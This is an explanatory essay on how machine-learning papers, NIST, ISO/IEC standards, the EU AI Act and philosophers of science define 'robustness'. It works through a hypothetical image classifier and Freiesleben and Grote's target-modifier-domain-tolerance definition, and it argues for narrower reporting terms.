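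Papers on language models also use "robust" without naming the change a model is supposed to withstand. Długosz and colleagues say that developers are working towards "increased robustness in reasoning", which could refer to new questions, new wording or distracting details. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* says that current models handle elementary arithmetic "robustly", but it tested them only on new names and numbers and on added clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues are more specific, calling o1-preview's performance robust "across all levels of difficulty". Its accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 95.4% as they made the questions longer or shorter, but fell to 77.4% when they added an irrelevant clause.

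## How standards, law and philosophers define robustness

Standards bodies and lawmakers have to define robustness more carefully than researchers do, because companies need to know what to test. Their definitions still differ, above all on whether robustness includes resistance to attack. A hypothetical image classifier illustrates these differences. It gets 4% of its training pictures and 5% of its test pictures wrong, so its generalisation gap is one point. Ordinary camera noise raises the error to 6%, and the worst permitted alteration raises it to 98%.

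### NIST's two names for one thing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats "robustness or generalizability" as a single property, which it defines as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The definition appears in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework.

NIST credits the definition to ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness from ISO and IEC, two international bodies that publish many technical standards jointly. The vocabulary lists fifteen characteristics of a trustworthy system (ISO/IEC, 2022). These include robustness but not generalizability, so NIST seems to have added the second name itself.

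The addition could mislead machine-learning researchers, who might take "generalizability" to mean a small gap between training and test error. NIST's meaning is broader, because its goal for robustness includes uses that nobody anticipated, and a random test split contains none of those. The invented classifier's one-point gap would therefore be poor evidence of robustness in NIST's sense. Its stability under camera noise is better evidence, and with tests in a few other settings it would probably qualify.

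NIST lists adversarial examples under "secure and resilient", so a system's failure under attack would count against that characteristic rather than robustness. The boundary between the two is not sharp, though, because NIST also writes that resilience relates to robustness and extends to adversarial use.

NIST adds the unusual condition that a robust system should minimise potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. A classifier that declines to answer in thick fog might meet this condition better than one that keeps guessing, even if the guesses are often right.

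NIST is revising the framework. According to NIST's page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House asked the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these changes affects the definition of robustness, but NIST could change the definition too.

### ISO/IEC and "any circumstances"

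Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks, an overview of test methods, defines robustness as an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances" (ISO/IEC, 2021). According to a note, the overview mainly covers changes in the input data, but the definition also allows for hardware failure. The quality standard ISO/IEC 25059 has similar wording, which the software-quality site arc42 quotes as maintaining "functional correctness under any circumstances".

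If "a variety of" is changed to "any", the invented classifier no longer counts as robust, because an attack is a circumstance. But no useful image classifier could meet the stricter definition, since none can recognise what is in a photograph taken in total darkness. A program that labels every picture "cat" would meet it, because its accuracy stays the same however badly someone damages the pictures.

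ISO/IEC narrow the definition in practice. Their workflow starts with the tester stating the robustness goals and choosing metrics, and ends with a decision on whether the network met the goals. They also describe robustness as performance on atypical data, "as opposed to the data expected in typical operations", and mention test data separately as a way to estimate generalisation error. By this description, the generalisation gap on an ordinary test set doesn't measure robustness.

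Part 2 covers formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour. It calls robustness "inseparable from the domain" in which the network operates (ISO/IEC, 2023). A domain is a set of possible inputs described by stated attributes. For a face detector, these might include a minimum size of 40 by 40 pixels and a limit on how much of the face is hidden. Part 2 has no entry for "robustness" in its list of terms and relies on the general AI vocabulary of ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022).

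Changes to the input may be natural or adversarial. For example, if a network correctly classifies a picture as a car, it may be required to give the same answer for every rotation of up to 5 degrees. A formal method then proves that the network meets this requirement, finds a counterexample or reaches no conclusion.

The method of checking matters as much as the stated domain. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical classifier specifies the domain as all changes no larger than ordinary camera noise. A statistical test draws random changes from this domain, and the classifier does well. A formal method has to check every change in the domain, including those an attacker would choose, and would find counterexamples for most pictures if the attacker's limit lies within the noise level. A draft part 3 from ISO/IEC covers statistical methods.

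Part 2 also defines two narrower terms. Stability is the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its input changes, and sensitivity is the extent to which it varies. The distinction is useful because a network should ignore noise but respond when a dog replaces a cat in an image. A note in the standard describes a more sensitive network as "less likely" to change its output when the change in input is informative, which is presumably an error for "more likely".

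### Two paragraphs of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act separates accidents from attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or decide university admissions, to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. On the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 covers "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit the system's weaknesses, including through adversarial examples. The recitals, which explain the Act's purposes but aren't strictly binding, make the same division. *Recital 75* adds "unexpected situations" to the accidents, and *Recital 76* treats attacks as a matter of cybersecurity.

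Suppose a mark on a scanned exam paper makes an automatic grader misread an answer. The failure concerns robustness if the mark is a coffee stain, but cybersecurity if a student drew it to fool the grader, even though the image and the wrong answer could be identical in both cases.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) traces this division through the drafting. An expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines included resistance to attack under "technical robustness and safety" and didn't mention cybersecurity. The Commission's 2020 White Paper still listed resistance to attack under robustness and accuracy, but the Commission's first draft of the Act moved it to cybersecurity. Recital 27, which refers back to the guidelines, kept the older meaning, so the final Act uses "technical robustness" in two ways.

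The division also conflicts with the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act, which covers accidental as well as deliberate threats. The conflict matters because a certificate under that law can count as proof that a system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

Nolte and colleagues note that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks. They infer that the standard for robustness is slightly stricter than the one for attacks, and suggest this is because providers have more control over accidents than over attackers. This explanation fits software faults better than fog or darkness, which providers can't control.

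Another difficulty is that the Act regulates whole systems, while most machine learning measurements are of models. Under paragraph 4, robustness can come from backup or fail-safe plans, so a grader that passes stained papers to a teacher might comply even if its model can't read them. The invented classifier has good noise stability and would probably help a system meet paragraph 4, but it would be a serious liability under paragraph 5 unless the rest of the system kept attackers away from it.

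The Act doesn't fix a measure of robustness either. Researchers usually compare accuracy on clean and altered data, but Nolte and colleagues warn that the result depends on the choice of accuracy metric. For example, under the strongest attack, the share of attack flows caught by Zaro's 1D-CNN intrusion detector fell from 99.9% to 18.7%. If 1% of traffic is hostile and 1% of harmless traffic sets off an alarm, the detector's overall accuracy falls only from 99.0% to 98.2%. A provider who reported only the drop in overall accuracy would therefore hide the detector's failure to catch most attacks.

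Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by 30 April 2025, with robustness and cybersecurity as separate items. Once the Commission accepts a standard as "harmonised", a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the law. In February 2025, Nolte and colleagues still expected the work to take a few years. CEN/CENELEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), a European edition of ISO/IEC 24029-1, gives an overview of methods but sets no required level of robustness.

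Under the current text of the EU AI Act, the duties in Article 15 take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as education, employment and law enforcement. They take effect on 2 August 2028 for products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys.

The table applies each wording to the invented classifier. The encyclopedia's definition is included for comparison.

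| Wording | Robust? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article | Yes | A small gap is enough |
| NIST | Probably | Attacks come under security |
| ISO/IEC 24029-1, definition | No | An attack is a circumstance |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Depends | The developer must state the domain and the changes |
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | Probably | Attacks come under paragraph 5 |
| AI Act, recital 27 | No | "Technical robustness" includes resistance to attack |

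### A target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, propose one definition meant to cover all these uses. They note that "robustness" doesn't appear in the indexes of three of the field's most influential textbooks. They argue that every use of the term has the same structure once someone supplies the missing parts, and they reject the idea that it is a loose label for unrelated things.

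The definition has four parts. The target is the thing that should stay stable, such as a model's error rate. The modifier is the thing that changes, such as the X-ray machine that supplies the pictures. The domain is the range of changes to consider, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. In symbols, a target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ if

$$d_T\big(T,\;T|_{do(M=m)}\big)\le\alpha_T\qquad\text{for all } m\in D_M$$

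where $D_M$ is the domain, $\alpha_T$ the tolerance and $d_T$ a measure of distance between two values of the target.

The expression $do(M=m)$ means that someone sets the modifier to $m$, rather than observing a case where it already has that value. Suppose hospitals with new X-ray machines also have younger patients. Comparing error rates between old and new machines would mix the effect of the machine with the effect of age. The formula concerns how the error would change if a hospital changed its machine and kept the same patients.

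For example, suppose a model has an error of 5% on the machine that supplied its training data, and 6%, 6%, 7% and 9% on four others. With a tolerance of three points, it isn't robust over all four because its error on the last machine is four points higher than on the first. It would be robust if the hospital never used that last machine or accepted a tolerance of four points.

Freiesleben and Grote treat robustness as a yes-or-no property that depends on the worst case in the domain, however unlikely. They contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which weights cases by their probability. If a model has an error of 5% at 99 hospitals and 60% at one, its average error is only 5.55%. But if the tolerance is ten percentage points at every hospital, the model isn't robust, because one hospital exceeds it.

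The distance in the formula treats improvements and losses alike. A model whose error drops from 20% to 5% in a new hospital has changed by 15 points, so it would fail a ten-point tolerance even though it improved. Counting only increases in error would fix this, and is presumably what most users of the definition would want.

### The three measures in this form

For all three measures, the target can be the trained model's error rate. The modifier and the domain differ.

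| Measure | Modifier | Domain | Change for the invented classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation gap | The examples used to calculate the error | From the training set to the whole source | 1 point |
| Noise stability | The strength of the random noise | From none to ordinary camera noise | 1 point |
| Resistance to attack | The alteration of each picture | Every alteration within the limit | 93 points |

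With a tolerance of two points, the classifier is robust to a change of examples and to camera noise, but not to attack.

Written out in full, the conditions for noise and attack are

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta_\sigma}\,\ell(f(x+\eta_\sigma),y)-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(f(x),y)\Big|\le\alpha\quad\text{for all }\sigma\le\sigma_{\max}$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(f(x),y)\le\alpha$$

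where $\eta_\sigma$ is noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and $\ell$ is the 0-1 loss.

The modifier for noise has to be its strength. If it were the individual noise pattern, the error would have to stay low for every pattern in the domain. Gaussian noise can produce any pattern, however unlikely, so the noise test would become an attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The usual test averages over patterns and takes the worst case only over strengths. It therefore includes some of the probability weighting that Freiesleben and Grote assign to uncertainty quantification.

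The domain for the generalisation gap also needs to be chosen carefully. If it included every possible sample of 1,000 examples, no imperfect classifier would be robust, because some possible sample would consist entirely of its mistakes. The table avoids this problem by comparing the training set only with the whole source, and Xu and Mannor's weak robustness does so by leaving out very unlikely test sets.

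The same form also makes some published claims easier to assess. In the tomato-leaf paper's cross-validation, the target is accuracy, the modifier is the choice of held-out tenth, and the domain is the ten parts of one collection. The researchers state no tolerance. "Robust to the choice of held-out tenth" is a fair description of the result, and few growers would take it to mean that the accuracy will hold in their own fields.

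### Is generalisation a kind of robustness?

In their discussion of i.i.d. data, Freiesleben and Grote say that robustness can be a concern even if training and deployment conditions are identical. A model may do well in training and testing but fail in use because its performance wasn't robust to "modifications in the test data sampling". The modifier (the thing that changes) is the sample in this case, which makes generalisation a kind of robustness.

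Later they argue that i.i.d. generalisation doesn't capture robustness, because it concerns a static environment and robustness concerns a changing one. They call i.i.d. generalisation a "necessary, though not sufficient condition for robustness".

The two passages are consistent if "robustness" in the later one means robustness to changes in the environment. Generalisation would then be one kind of robustness and a precondition for another. But the broad reading fits the formal definition better, because the modifier can be anything earlier in the development process, including the sample.

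Their examples for the i.i.d. case are also problematic. In one, a COVID-19 model relies on doctors' handwritten notes on the X-rays, and the notes are missing when hospitals use the model, which is a distribution shift. In another, most of the COVID-19 cases in the training data are women. This could be chance in a small i.i.d. sample, but in a large one it would suggest that the data came from a different population.

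If the test set is truly i.i.d. and nobody used it to choose the model, the error in deployment is unlikely to be much higher than the test error. A model with a true error of 8% would have less than one chance in 1,000 of showing an error of 5% or lower on 1,000 test examples. The failures that Freiesleben and Grote describe are real and important, but most of them belong in their later discussion of changing environments.

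### Stable and inaccurate

The claim that generalisation is necessary for robustness conflicts with their definition of robustness. They say a model generalises if it has a low error on unseen data from the same source. The program that answers "cat" to everything has an error of 90% on ten equally common classes, so it doesn't generalise. But its error stays at 90% under any amount of noise, blur or attack, so it satisfies the formula with a tolerance of zero.

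The claim also fails if generalisation is defined as a small gap. The classifier that memorised coin flips has a gap of 50 percentage points, yet its error on new examples is perfectly robust to small alterations.

Freiesleben and Grote come close to accepting this. They write that if a target is stable under every possible change to the modifier, robustness is "trivially given". They also mention saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a model's answer. Some of these maps stay much the same when researchers change the model, which is a fault because the maps are meant to explain that model. Freiesleben and Grote call this a robustness result with a negative interpretation.

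They say that analysing a model's robustness is only meaningful once the model generalises well enough, and that if it generalises badly, "robustness is the least of its problems". That is good advice about which models to test, but it doesn't make accuracy part of the meaning of robustness.

### A limit on the error itself

The introductory chapter *Machine Learning Robustness*, by Houssem Ben Braiek and Foutse Khomh, builds on Freiesleben and Grote's account and repeats that i.i.d. generalisation is necessary but not sufficient. Its definition differs in a way that makes the claim easier to defend. A model is robust if changes in its input, within a stated domain, don't push its performance "below the permitted tolerance level". The most natural reading is a limit on the error itself:

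$$\text{err}(m)\le\tau\qquad\text{for all } m\in D_M$$

If the domain includes unaltered data from the original source, a robust model must have an error of at most $\tau$ on that data too, so the definition requires low error on new data. The generalisation gap also can't exceed $\tau$, because training error is never below zero. The always-cat program fails this definition if $\tau$ is 10%.

The dispute over "necessary" therefore depends largely on whether the tolerance limits the error itself or the change in error. An inaccurate model can be robust only in the second case.

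Braiek and Khomh depart from the second version when they describe a robustness score, which is the same ratio of altered to clean accuracy that Laugros and colleagues used, with 1 as the ideal. The always-cat program scores exactly 1, so a developer who followed only the score would rank it first, even though Braiek and Khomh's definition rules it out.

A limit on the error doesn't show why a model fails. Suppose one model has an error of 12% in all weather, and another has an error of 2% in sunshine and 60% in fog. Neither is robust under a limit of 10%, but the first needs better accuracy overall and the second needs to cope with fog. A developer would therefore want to know both the clean error and the increase in fog.

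NIST and the EU require accuracy separately from robustness. The program that always answers "cat" may be robust under their wordings, but that alone would not make it trustworthy or compliant. This seems better than adding accuracy to the definition of robustness.

Braiek and Khomh also list reproducibility as an indicator that a team is on the way to a robust model. By reproducibility they mean that training on two samples from the same source leads to much the same conclusions. They argue that this implies a small gap between training error and true error. The argument resembles the one from algorithmic stability, and it is reasonable for the gap. But reproducibility provides no evidence about how the model handles fog or attackers, because both samples come from the same source.

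### Robustness or out-of-distribution generalisation

Another possibility is to extend the term "generalisation". Many researchers call good performance on data from a different source "out-of-distribution generalisation", which makes the word "robustness" unnecessary for that meaning.

Freiesleben and Grote object that "out-of-distribution generalisation" doesn't specify which new sources matter or how large a loss is acceptable. The same is true of "robustness" until someone states the domain and the tolerance, and a developer could add those details to either term. Their objection that out-of-distribution generalisation covers only performance is stronger. A bank might want the explanation for a refused loan to stay the same when it retrains its model, and "generalisation" would be an odd word for that.

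They also distinguish robustness from extrapolation, which is prediction outside the range of the training data. The relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same in extrapolation, but it may shift in a changing environment. For instance, loss of smell was a weaker sign of COVID-19 by late 2022 than it had been in 2020, so a model that had learned the 2020 pattern perfectly would still have become less accurate.

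### One broad word or several narrow ones

The best argument for a single broad word is that the same failure can have several causes. The stained exam paper and the doctored one may need the same repair, and a developer who assigns them to separate teams could fix one and forget the other. People are also unlikely to give up such a popular word. Freiesleben and Grote's four parts at least suggest questions to ask whenever someone uses it.

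But their common form doesn't mean that the different kinds of robustness have a common cause or tend to occur together. For the invented classifier, filling in "camera noise" gives a change of one point and filling in "attack" gives a change of 93 points. The shared formula gives no way to infer the second number from the first.

The qualifications are also easy to lose. A paper may state the target, modifier, domain and tolerance in its methods section and then call the model "robust" in its title. NIST's phrase "robustness or generalizability" merges two ideas, even in a document written to define them. Narrower terms such as "generalisation gap", "noise stability" and "adversarial accuracy" keep their meaning better when quoted, because each one names what is measured.

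Using separate terms can cause problems too. The AI Act's division between robustness and cybersecurity led to an inconsistent recital and a conflict with an older law. Those problems come mostly from classifying failures by the intent behind them, which testing a model can't reveal. Classifying them by how they are measured avoids this, because adding random noise and searching for the worst case are different procedures regardless of intent.

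The narrow terms are therefore better for reporting results. "Robust" does little harm in a summary if it is followed by "to" and a stated limit. The developer of the invented classifier could write that it is robust to ordinary camera noise, which raises its error from 5% to 6%, and that an attack within the stated limit raises its error to 98%. A reader using any of the official definitions could then work out whether the classifier counts as robust.
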